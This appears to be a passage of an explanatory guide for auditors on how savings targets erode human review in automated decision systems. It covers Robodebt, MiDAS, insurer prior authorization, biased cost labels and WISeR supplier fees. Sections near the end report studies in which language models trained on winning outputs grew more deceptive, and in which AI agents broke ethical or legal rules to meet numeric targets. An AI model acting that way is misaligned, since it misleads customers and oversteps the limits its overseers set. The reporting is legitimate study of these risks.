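Logs can shorten that time. A well-designed system records every score, every change of threshold, and how long each reviewer had a file open. An auditor could use these records as the inspectors used the spike at eight minutes, to find, for example, that referrals drop every March, just before the office reports its savings. No hospital in 2002 had records this complete. But the office has to decide to keep the logs, and someone independent has to read them, since the audit hole was not mainly a shortage of data. Logs also don't show whether the decisions they record were right. The 25 patients who lost their sight appear in the record because people filled in incident forms after the harm.

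Automation can weaken another source of information, the staff, because an office that lets software decide every claim has fewer people who see the work every day. Nursing-home inspectors got their tips from such people. In 2000 St George's, an NHS hospital trust, twice drew attention to its own failures in heart and lung transplants and suspended the programme before the government acted.

Unpredictable checks are easier with AI systems. A hospital that knew when officials would measure its performance could prepare by cancelling operations for that period. An auditor of an AI system can pick decisions at random from last month's log, when it is too late for the office to prepare, as long as nobody in the office can edit the log.

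## Check whether human review was cut to reach the saving

A savings figure doesn't show whether an office cut waste or cut the people who catch its mistakes, so an auditor has to check other records. Five signs suggest that the office cut human review.

| Sign | Record to ask for |
|---|---|
| Decisions grow faster than the reviewing staff | Monthly decisions and reviewer hours, starting a year before launch |
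| People have to disprove the system's finding | Share of adverse decisions that rest on a missing reply |
| Reviewers have only seconds per case | Log of how long each reviewer kept a file open |
| Staff suffer for departing from the system's output | Performance targets and disciplinary records |
| Managers turned down a safer design because of its cost | Business case and minutes of the meeting that chose the design |

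None of these signs proves harm. For example, a council that uses software to update addresses should handle more forms with fewer staff. The signs matter most when a system takes over decisions that used to need a person's judgement.

### Volume and reviewing staff

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how far the volume of cases can outgrow human review. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported while on benefits with the yearly pay their employers had reported to the tax office. Before 2015, a mismatch only started an investigation. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details. Officers investigated about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. These details come from the Royal Commission's overview of its findings, reprinted on the legal blog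 barnoldlaw as *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

Officials wanted to pursue the remaining mismatches too. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, quotes an internal email from November 2014 stating that the department had the staff for about 30,000 reviews that year but had mismatches for 260,000 people from a single tax year. Officials' proposal to ministers covered 866,857 mismatches from three tax years and forecast gross savings of A$1.2 billion. At 30,000 a year, officers would have needed almost 29 years to review them all.

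The 2015 budget forecast A$1.7 billion in savings over five years from a wider package, most of it from this measure. In September 2016 the department went from a trial with around 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers had reviewed in a year. According to the overview on barnoldlaw, taking staff out of most cases was "critical to achieving the predicted savings". That statement is better evidence than the growth in volume because it links the loss of review directly to the forecast. An auditor can look for the same link elsewhere by checking how many minutes of staff time a forecast allows for each case.

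A private insurer planned a smaller change of the same kind. Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to Medicare, the US health programme for older people. The government pays insurers a set amount per member, so they keep more when members use less care. They require prior authorization for many treatments, meaning the insurer must agree before the patient gets the care. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages from the three largest of these insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS.

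In January 2019, CVS projected that authorization requests in its Medicare Advantage division would rise by 16 percent that year, while the clinical team that reviewed them would shrink from 242 people to 220. Each reviewer would then have 28 percent more requests, leaving about 22 percent less time for each. Software that approved the easy requests could have made up the difference. CVS was planning such a system, but told the subcommittee that the system didn't start until August 2020 and then covered only a limited number of procedures.

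### Who has to prove the mistake

Robodebt notices told people to go online and explain the mismatch. If they didn't reply, or only confirmed their yearly pay, the software spread that pay evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole tax year. Suppose a student earns A$13,000 between July and December, then has no work and claims benefits from January to June. The software spreads the pay over the year's 26 fortnights, so it treats the student as having earned A$500 in each fortnight on benefits and may demand money back. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, so the student owes nothing.

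People who wanted to disprove a debt might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact. By late January 2017 the department had used averaged pay to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had been through the online system.

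Officials considered the risk of wrong debts. One told the Royal Commission that the consensus in discussions with the department's lawyers was that internal reviews and appeals dealt with it well enough. But according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, policy advisers in another department had warned in November 2014 that the proposal could discourage people from appealing. The debt notices also didn't explain how the debts were calculated, which made it hard for people to know what to appeal against.

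In the invented benefits office, somebody else paid for the errors. In Robodebt, a wrong debt counted towards the saving until someone overturned it. Officials' own analysis in December 2014 found that averaging income increased debts by 13 percent, so the least accurate part of the method also increased the forecast saving.

The scheme never delivered the promised savings, and the Royal Commission put its net cost to the government at A$565 million, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries. After the government conceded in 2019 that averaged pay couldn't prove a debt, it refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The New Daily (2023) puts the 2020 settlement at A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and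 only A$112 million was compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

Michigan had already tried something similar. In October 2013 its unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, software that checked for fraud by comparing claimants' records with those of employers. MiDAS sent claimants a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped using, and could record a finding of fraud if they didn't answer in time. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount. According to press reports, the agency cut about a third of its staff around the time it introduced the system. Claimants who sued the system's suppliers in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* alleged that MiDAS also spread their pay evenly, in this case over the weeks of a quarter.

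In 2017 Michigan finished reviewing 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first two years. The software had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85 percent of those were wrong, compared with 44 percent of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

Asking people for information isn't always unfair. Someone who changed jobs last month can probably supply a payslip faster than an officer can get one from the employer. The key is what the system does when nobody replies. If it closes the case or passes it to an officer, the office still has to establish the facts. If it decides against the person who was asked, the missing reply replaces the checks an officer used to do.

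### Seconds per case

An insurer can have a doctor sign every refusal without having the doctor review the claim. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, which checks whether a patient's diagnosis is one that Cigna accepts for a given test or procedure. If it wasn't, a Cigna doctor could sign the refusal in a batch with others, without opening the patient's file. According to internal records, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

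That comes to 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending even one minute on each claim would have taken 5,000 hours, or 50 times as long.

Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap tests. It also said the system doesn't deny anyone care, because the check happens after treatment. That distinction is fair, but the patient may still have to pay the bill. Members sued Cigna in California in 2023, alleging that its doctors had not done the individual reviews promised in the members' plans. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

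Spending less time per case can be harmless. UnitedHealthcare tested a tool that points reviewers to the relevant evidence in a patient's records, and a company committee heard in April 2021 that it cut six to ten minutes from each review. If reviewers had been spending those minutes searching through documents, the patient lost nothing. To check whether faster reviews led to worse decisions, an auditor can have an independent clinician recheck a random sample from before and after the change. The 1.2-second reviews need no such test, since nobody can read a medical file that fast.

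### Staff who can't disagree with the system

Reviewers with enough time may still follow the software if disagreeing with it hurts their careers. This is the main allegation about nH Predict, an algorithm that uses data on similar patients to estimate how long a patient will need in a nursing facility. It belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealthcare's parent group bought in 2020. The subcommittee cites press reports that UnitedHealthcare set reviewers performance goals that included following the algorithm's recommendations closely. In one case from 2019, before the purchase, a document appears to show that nH Predict forecast a stay of 16.6 days. The patient's lawyer says naviHealth refused further coverage on day 17.

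One case can't show a general practice, since some patients will be ready to leave when the algorithm predicts. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They allege that the company replaced doctors' judgement with the algorithm's estimate, that employees who departed from it risked discipline or dismissal, and that more than 90 percent of appealed refusals were reversed. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's rules. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and bad faith continue. The judge did not rule on how reviewers used the algorithm.

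The evidence from Robodebt is somewhat stronger. In January 2017 a whistleblower claimed that officers weren't allowed to check the system's results against evidence that people or their employers had already provided. A ministerial media statement called the claims incorrect. But the department had also seen the need for a manual check, which the Royal Commission took as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The officials who made decisions about the scheme measured success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved, so an officer who stopped to correct a debt would have lowered both.

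Rules of this kind may never appear in an oversight policy. An auditor is more likely to find them in bonus schemes, targets for agreement with the software, or instructions that supervisors email to their teams. Asking former reviewers about them also helps.

### Safer designs that cost too much

The best evidence of a trade-off is a document in which managers compare two designs and choose the one that saves more. CVS produced such a document in November 2019, while it was developing a model to approve hospital and nursing-facility stays automatically. Staff would still review any request the model didn't approve. CVS tested the model at two settings on nearly half a million past requests from Medicare Advantage members.

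| | "Maximize savings" | "Maximize auto-approvals" |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals that CVS staff would have refused | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Net result for CVS | $3.6 million gain | More than $400,000 loss |

CVS called these approvals "mistakes". The calculation compared the staff time the model saved with the cost of the care CVS would have to pay for, and left out patients whom reviewers wrongly refused. CVS then focused on the savings setting, although it told the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that it kept trying to approve more cases automatically. It first used the model in May 2023, and only for skilled nursing facilities.

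In this case, the design with less human review was safer for patients. CVS had little reason to choose it, according to figures in a presentation from October 2022. Automatically approving 174,000 admissions would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 each. Refusing 225,000 admissions had saved $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each. At those rates, an insurer can afford plenty of reviewers if they refuse enough requests. Earlier that year, CVS had shelved a plan to require prior authorization less often because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

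CVS used people to stop approvals that would have cost it money, much like an office that keeps its reviewers on approvals and takes them off refusals. Patients whom these reviewers wrongly refused had to rely on an appeal.

Robodebt's designers also had a safer option, since officers could already require employers to say what they had paid and when. The policy advisers who criticised the proposal in 2014 pointed this out, but the brief to ministers presented the existing process mainly as a staff-intensive obstacle to doing more reviews. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that officials document the assumptions and data behind such savings forecasts and give them to the finance department. If officials also had to include the cost of the design with checks left in, the documents would show how much of the saving came from removing those checks.

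### Whether the savings target was to blame

These cases are famous because they went wrong. If a hundred offices cut review to meet a target and five of them cause a scandal, inquiries will describe only those five. The same signs may be common in offices that do no harm, so finding one is a reason to recheck some decisions but not to condemn the system.

Robodebt's method was also unlawful, and more staff wouldn't necessarily have fixed that. In 2015 the department ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases but still raised debts from tax-office data when people didn't reply. Staff who have to apply a wrong rule will produce wrong debts. The safeguard in the old process was checking with the employer, and the department could have dropped that step without cutting any staff.

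Politics and dishonesty contributed too. The minister responsible for social services had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled another department while the proposal was being prepared, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corruption. Still, the savings target helps explain why the department wanted to use averaging, which was unlawful. Averaging let it raise a debt without asking an employer anything, and achieving the forecast savings without averaging would have taken far more staff.

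The insurers' figures also have several possible explanations. UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7 percent of requests for post-acute care (care in a facility after a hospital stay) in 2019, 10.9 percent in 2020, 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Its refusal rate for all requests barely moved, from 7.3 to 7.6 percent. For skilled nursing facilities, the rate rose from 1.4 percent in 2019 to 12.6 percent in 2022, the first full year that naviHealth managed those requests. The company was introducing several kinds of automation over the same period. One model it tested in early 2021 made reviews faster and increased refusals.

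According to UnitedHealthcare's minutes, the extra refusals came from evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That could be true, in which case the software corrected human mistakes. The subcommittee found no sign that the model had replaced clinicians in deciding refusals. It also cites studies in which Medicare Advantage patients used less post-acute care than patients in traditional Medicare and did as well or better, although most of those studies use data from 2018 or earlier. The timing makes it reasonable to suspect that automation caused the extra refusals, but the contractor changed at almost the same time.

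Refusals can also rise without evidence of automation. Humana's refusal rate for long-term acute care hospitals, the most expensive kind of post-acute care, grew by 54 percent between 2020 and 2022. The increase followed training sessions that stressed the cost of these hospitals and how to explain a refusal. Part of it may have been a return to normal, since Humana had relaxed some rules during the pandemic. But if the training contributed, pressure to save can change decisions even when people make all of them.

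People also make many mistakes without such pressure. Michigan's 44 percent error rate in cases where staff took part is terrible, even though it is about half the rate for the software alone. The figures don't show how many errors staff prevented, because the agency didn't assign cases to them at random. Staff may have received the easier cases, or those in which the claimant had replied.

### A comparison that could settle it

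Newer American data come closer to a fair test. The US health department's inspector general reviewed requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. Its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, found that naviHealth refused 14 percent of the requests it handled, while insurers' own staff refused 11 percent and other contractors 9 percent. Outsourcing alone therefore doesn't explain naviHealth's higher rate. But the three groups may have had different patients, and the comparison doesn't show who was working to a savings target.

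The appeals also don't show how many refusals were wrong. Patients and their providers appealed 18 percent of the refusals, and insurers reversed 95 percent of those. If every reversal corrected a real mistake, at least 17 percent of all refusals were wrong. The share could be much higher, because nobody tested the 82 percent that were not appealed. It could also be a little lower, if some appeals succeeded because the provider supplied missing paperwork. An earlier study by the same inspector general avoided this problem by examining a sample of refusals from 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. It found that 13 percent of the refused authorization requests met Medicare's rules, though it covered many kinds of care.

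Comparing Medicare Advantage with traditional Medicare could show what happens when an insurer has to approve care in advance, since traditional Medicare rarely requires prior authorization outside the new WISeR pilot, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. The comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the savings target, because the programmes also differ in how they pay for care and in who joins them.

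Isolating the effect of a savings target would require comparing offices that have one with similar offices that use the same software but have no target. Suppose forty councils install the same system and start with the same number of reviewers per claim. A ministry gives twenty randomly chosen councils a savings target and tells the rest to run the system within their existing budgets. Every quarter, outside caseworkers recheck a random sample of decisions from each council without knowing which group it belongs to.

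If the error rate rises from 5 to 8 percent in the councils with a target and from 5 to 6 percent in the others, the target has added about two percentage points. The one-point rise in both groups comes from the software or something else that affected every council. Reviewer hours can help show why the target raised errors. If hours fell mainly in the councils with a target, and errors rose most where hours fell most, reduced human review is the likely cause. If hours stayed the same, managers may have changed a threshold or pressured staff to agree with the system.

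A ministry that won't assign the target at random could introduce it region by region and compare the regions that have it with those still waiting. Researchers could also choose systems from a public register soon after launch, before anyone knows how they will turn out. The sample would then include successes and failures that never lead to an inquiry.

Nobody can check whether the American insurers cut human review to reach their savings until they disclose how many people review requests. In 2026 two senators asked UnitedHealthcare, CVS and Humana for yearly numbers since 2023 of the employees, contractors and doctors who review post-acute requests, and of refusals and successful appeals. The senators set a deadline of 28 July 2026, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*. Three insurers are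 too few to separate the effect of staffing from everything else that changed, but the numbers would at least show whether CVS's 2019 plan, with more requests and fewer reviewers, became normal.

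## Check what the system is being tuned to do

An office can keep all its reviewers and still tune its AI to improve a savings figure. Payroll records won't show this, so an auditor should ask what the model predicts, who set its thresholds, and which measures the engineers try to raise, such as the share of calls that never reach staff. If the office uses an AI agent, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, the auditor should also check the agent's instructions for targets.

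### Cost as a stand-in for illness

A prediction model learns from past cases, each with a *label*, the outcome the model is meant to predict. Cost is a tempting label because organisations already keep billing records. American hospitals and insurers use cost predictions to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used model of this kind at a large academic hospital.

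The model predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, in part because they faced more barriers to getting it. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

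The researchers then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the label. When the label was total cost, Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the 3 percent of patients with the highest scores. When it was the number of active chronic conditions, their share rose to 26.7 percent. (The paper's better-known figures, 17.7 and 46.5 percent, come from a separate simulation. It replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin.)

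A good label can still include costs. The third model predicted only avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the Black share was 21.0 percent, more than halfway to the result for illness. This label also fits the programme's purpose better, since extra nursing can prevent an emergency but not the cost of routine care. The model's manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own national data. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent.

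An auditor who tested only how well the original model predicted costs would have passed it. The useful test is whether patients with the same score are equally ill, which requires collecting data on illness.

### Where the threshold sits

The hospital also set two thresholds. If a patient scored above the 97th percentile, it automatically identified them for the programme. For patients between the 55th and 97th, it sent their doctors background information and asked whether the patient would benefit. It did not prompt doctors about patients below the 55th.

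Suppose a hospital with 50,000 patients uses these thresholds, and a doctor spends five minutes on each prompt. Doctors consider 21,000 patients, which takes 1,750 hours. If a manager raises the lower threshold to the 75th percentile, they consider 11,000 and the hospital saves about 833 hours. The model's predictions are as accurate as before. But among the patients doctors no longer consider, Black patients are, on average, sicker than White patients with the same scores, so the higher threshold adds to the harm from the label.

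The doctors did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 percent, and the difference could be due to chance. Choosing the sickest patients within each band of scores would have raised it to 26.9 percent. Eligibility rules also affected who joined, so the doctors weren't wholly responsible. Still, changing the label did far more than adding a person, and an office whose system has a biased objective shouldn't expect its reviewers to correct the bias.

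### Two objectives for the same tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can audit only a small share of the people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers. It could look for claimants who received too much credit, or for those who underpaid tax in any way, including by hiding business income. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues simulated both objectives in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), using audits of randomly selected taxpayers. In each simulation the IRS audited 1.45 percent of claimants, as it did in reality.

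| How the IRS selects claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual audits, tax year 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Changing the objective from finding overclaimed credits to finding the most unpaid tax reverses the disparity. Large credit overclaims often come from mistakes about which children a taxpayer may claim, and these mistakes were more common among Black claimants. The largest sums of unpaid tax came from people with undeclared business income, who were disproportionately not Black.

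The credit objective is much cheaper to pursue than total underreporting. An audit costs the IRS $369.70 if the return shows substantial business income and $23.09 if it doesn't. Targeting total underreporting would raise the share of audits that involve such income from 3 to 93 percent, which would raise the average cost of an audit from about $33 to $345. The average underreporting found per audit would rise from $5,952 to $10,164. The IRS would spend $312 more per audit and find $4,212 more in underreporting.

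An agency judged on its cost per audit would reject that exchange. One with a fixed budget might too, because it could afford only a tenth as many audits and would find about $29 per dollar spent instead of $178. These ratios are rough, since the agency would presumably find less per audit as it did more of them. But they show that a limited budget can push an agency towards cheap cases even when it cares about revenue. Elzayn and colleagues think fairer selection need not conflict with efficient enforcement, though they expect the IRS would have to audit fewer of these claimants at first.

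The IRS's cheapest audits are those in which it sends a letter, gets no reply and refuses the credit. Failing to reply doesn't prove that a claim was wrong, and it is more common among Black taxpayers. An audit model tuned to keep costs low could therefore end up selecting people who don't answer letters, much as Robodebt turned missing replies into debts.

The study has limits. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. The details of the real selection process are secret, so they inferred its objective from public documents and from how closely their credit simulation matches the actual audits. That objective doesn't explain the whole disparity. Even if the IRS knew exactly who had overclaimed the most credit, it would audit 2.31 percent of Black claimants and 1.23 percent of others, a smaller gap than the real one.

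### Calls that never reach staff

Companies often judge customer-service AI by its *resolution rate*, the share of conversations it settles without staff, and some suppliers charge for each resolution. Intercom set a price of 99 cents per resolution for its AI agent, Fin. It counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves after the last answer without asking for more help, so a customer who gives up can count as a resolution. Zendesk, a competitor, waits until a conversation has gone quiet and then has a language model judge whether the AI dealt with the request. This should exclude some of the people who gave up, although a transcript can't show whether a promised refund arrived.

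Suppose 10,000 customers contact a company's chatbot. It helps 5,000 of them, 2,000 give up and 3,000 reach a member of staff. If customers who give up count as resolved and the supplier charges $0.99 per resolution, the resolution rate is 70 percent and the supplier earns $6,930, including $1,980 for customers it didn't help. An engineer who makes the button for reaching a person harder to find might cause another 1,000 to give up. The rate would rise to 80 percent and the supplier would earn $990 more. The engineer may see only a chart on which the new page layout did better than the old one, with no sign of the customers who gave up.

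Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of a firm that reconsidered. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer-service chats in the first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to profit that year. Klarna also reported a 25 percent fall in repeat enquiries. This is better evidence than a resolution rate, because customers whose problems remain will often come back. In May 2025, however, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

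Klarna kept the assistant, which by late 2025 was doing the work of more than 850 agents by the company's count, but restored customers' access to human agents. It had a commercial reason to do so, since its customers can pay another way.

The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, reports a similar measure for its national telephone line. According to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), call routing and automated voice recognition were "handling 40 percent of calls", and the average time to answer had fallen from 28 minutes in the 2024 financial year to 5.6 minutes. "Handling" could mean only routing a call to the right place, which is useful but doesn't answer the caller's question, and the figure may also include people who hung up in frustration.

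The improvement may well be real, because a shorter wait helps everyone who does get through. But ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026) reported that the agency's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, was defending its service against complaints about staff cuts and long waits as recently as June 2026. The agency could settle much of the argument from its own records by taking a random sample of callers who dealt only with the automated system and checking how many called again, visited an office or missed a payment within a month. It would also need to explain how it counts callers who hang up or accept a callback in its average.

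### Training on whatever wins

Engineers can also raise a metric by training a model on the outputs that scored best. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote competing sales pitches from real product descriptions, and a panel of 20 simulated customers, played by another language model, chose between them. The researchers then trained each model on the winning pitches. In a variant, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They repeated the experiment with election messages and social media posts, judged by simulated voters and readers.

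Harmful behaviour became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The headline figures make the change sound larger than it was. A "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" means Llama's misleading pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of the total, or about three more in every thousand. The largest increase was in false claims in Qwen's social media posts, which rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, while Llama's false claims fell in the same task.

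More deception did not always bring more sales. The paper's summary lists that 14 percent rise alongside a 6.3 percent gain in sales, but the two numbers appear to come from different training methods. The method with the larger sales gain raised Llama's misleading pitches by only 5.7 percent. It also raised Qwen's from 0.91 to 1.43 percent, while Qwen's sales hardly improved.

Savings could have a similar effect, though this is an inference from small models and simulated customers. Suppose a benefits office trains a model to write decision letters and rewards letters that lead to few phone calls. The model might learn to explain decisions more clearly, but it might also learn to leave out the paragraph about appeals. Both would lower the office's phone costs, so someone has to read a sample of letters from before and after training to see what changed.

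### A target in the agent's instructions

The quickest way to tune an AI agent is to give it a numerical target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 simulated work tasks in which an agent might have to break an ethical, legal or safety rule to meet a performance target. One version of each task ordered the agent to reach the target, while the other only mentioned the target and what depended on it. Four AI models then judged whether the agent had intentionally broken a rule.

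Most of the 12 models broke rules in at least a quarter of runs. Rates ranged from zero in 80 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20, with GPT-5.5 at 21.2 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 43.8 percent. Softening the instructions is a weak safeguard, because the simple average across models was 33 percent when the instructions demanded the target and 29 percent when they only mentioned it. Three models, including GPT-5.5, broke rules more often when the instructions only mentioned the target.

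Newer models weren't reliably better than their predecessors. The violation rate rose in four model families and fell in five. Li and colleagues designed the tasks to create a conflict, so they warn that these rates don't predict how often agents misbehave in real use. The experiment also didn't test agents without a target, so it can't show how many violations the target caused.

An office can fill that gap by testing its own system. If the instructions tell an agent to keep the average cost per claim below £3, a tester can run the same 500 old claims with and without that sentence. If the agent requests fewer documents and refuses more claims with the sentence included, the office knows the target is causing the change. The office should run this test before choosing a model, because results in the study differed much more between models than between the two wordings.

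### Tasks finished without help

AI laboratories also measure their own systems, and their measures may influence what kind of agent they build. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) counts how many research tasks its agents complete without human help. The agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running models.

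This is a sensible way to measure how close OpenAI is to automating research, which the public has good reason to want to know, but it is a poor way to choose an office agent. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks.

| Result | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without help | 46 | 40 |
| Asked for help, then correct | 0 | 50 |
| Wrong without asking | 54 | 10 |

X does better on unaided completion, but Y gets 90 tasks right and X only 46. A developer who tuned an agent to raise unaided completion could end up with one that guesses when it should ask. OpenAI reports unaided completion as a sign of progress, but that doesn't mean it trains its agents to maximise that measure.

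An earlier OpenAI report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), comes closer to giving credit for help. It counts a task as successful even if a person intervened, and reports how often that happened. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. But the figure doesn't distinguish an agent that asked a good question from one that a researcher had to rescue, and the analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

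The September report also describes a check that customer-service companies could copy. Researchers were posting fewer questions in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels. They might have just been asking elsewhere, so OpenAI looked for a matching rise in its other human-run support channels. To its knowledge, there was none.

Public bodies can't yet rely on published tests to fill the gap. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) examined 1,304 papers on tests for AI agents and found none that met all their criteria for public-sector use. They want tests to report cost and fairness as well as success. Reporting cost is reasonable because the cost of running different agents can vary enormously. But a test that measured both cost and success would still favour X if it counted asking for help as failure.

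Some measures do reward asking. Anthropic reported in February 2026 how often its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification, separately from how often people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped more than twice as often as people did. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, proposes a scoring rule for questions that also works for tasks. A correct answer earns 1 point, admitting uncertainty earns 0, and a wrong answer loses

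t ÷ (1 − t)

points, where t is the level of confidence the tester requires. A model that has a probability p of being right gains from answering only if p is greater than t. If t is 75 percent, each mistake costs 3 points. Counting a request for help as 0, X scores 46 − 162 = −116 and Y scores 40 − 30 = 10.

An agent that asked about everything would score 0 under this rule and still beat X, but it would waste a great deal of staff time. An office therefore also needs to know how many requests were useful. It can rerun 50 tasks on which the agent asked for help, this time telling the agent to decide alone. If the agent gets 30 wrong, at least 30 of the questions were worth asking. If it gets only two wrong, the office can safely let the agent ask less often on that kind of task.

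## Pay suppliers without rewarding wrongful refusals

Suppliers also tune their AI, and those paid a share of the savings have a reason to tune it towards refusing requests. In January 2026 Medicare began testing this kind of payment in a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. Its payment rules are public, so anyone can estimate what a supplier gains by refusing a request it should have approved.

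The WISeR pilot brings prior authorization to traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. In 2023, traditional Medicare made 0.01 prior authorization decisions per member, against 1.8 in Medicare Advantage, according to figures cited by the Congressional Research Service. The pilot covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It applies to 41 types of service that the government considers vulnerable to fraud, waste and abuse (Brown University School of Public Health, *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services*, 2026). Steroid injections for back pain are the most common of these. Six companies, one in each state, review the requests, and the government encourages them to use AI.

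There is a reasonable case for the pilot. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, cited an estimate that waste makes up about 25 percent of US health spending. Unnecessary operations also expose patients to pain and complications. A share of the savings gives reviewers a reason to look carefully, which they may not do if they earn the same whatever they find.

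### How the fee works

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the fee for each refusal that stands:

fee = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

The *regional benchmark* is what Medicare usually spends in that area when a patient has the treatment, including most other services on the same day but not the patient's share of the bill. The *discount* is the percentage of claims for the treatment that Medicare refused in that state in 2025 as not medically necessary. The *quality multiplier* ranges from 90 to 100 percent and depends on measures such as accuracy and speed.

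Suppose the benchmark is $2,000, the discount is 10 percent and the supplier has the full multiplier. The supplier then earns $2,000 × 0.9 × 0.25 = $450 for a refusal and nothing for an approval.

The discount is a sensible baseline because it stops suppliers from collecting a fee for refusals that would have happened anyway. The benchmark is less convincing. If a patient who can't have the $2,000 treatment gets $800 of other care, Medicare saves $1,200, but the formula still counts $1,800.

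The fee also depends on refusals, which aren't the same as savings. A supplier that persuaded doctors to stop requesting useless injections would save Medicare money but lose fees. CMS requires suppliers to educate doctors about better alternatives, but suppliers aren't paid for this under the formula.

### What a wrongful refusal earns

Now suppose the supplier refuses a request that meets Medicare's rules. The doctor can resubmit it, and if the supplier then approves it, the fee disappears. Assume that this happens to 30 percent of wrongful refusals, that nobody challenges the rest, and that each resubmission costs the supplier $60. Compared with approving the request at once, a wrongful refusal earns an average of

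0.7 × $450 − 0.3 × $60 = $297.

Taking back the fee is therefore not enough to make the supplier careful. CMS would also have to charge a penalty for each overturned refusal, and since it could collect only 30 percent of the time, the penalty would have to be $297 ÷ 0.3 = $990. In general the penalty is

P = F × (1 − q) ÷ q − c,

where F is the fee, q is the share of wrongful refusals that get overturned and c is the cost of a resubmission.

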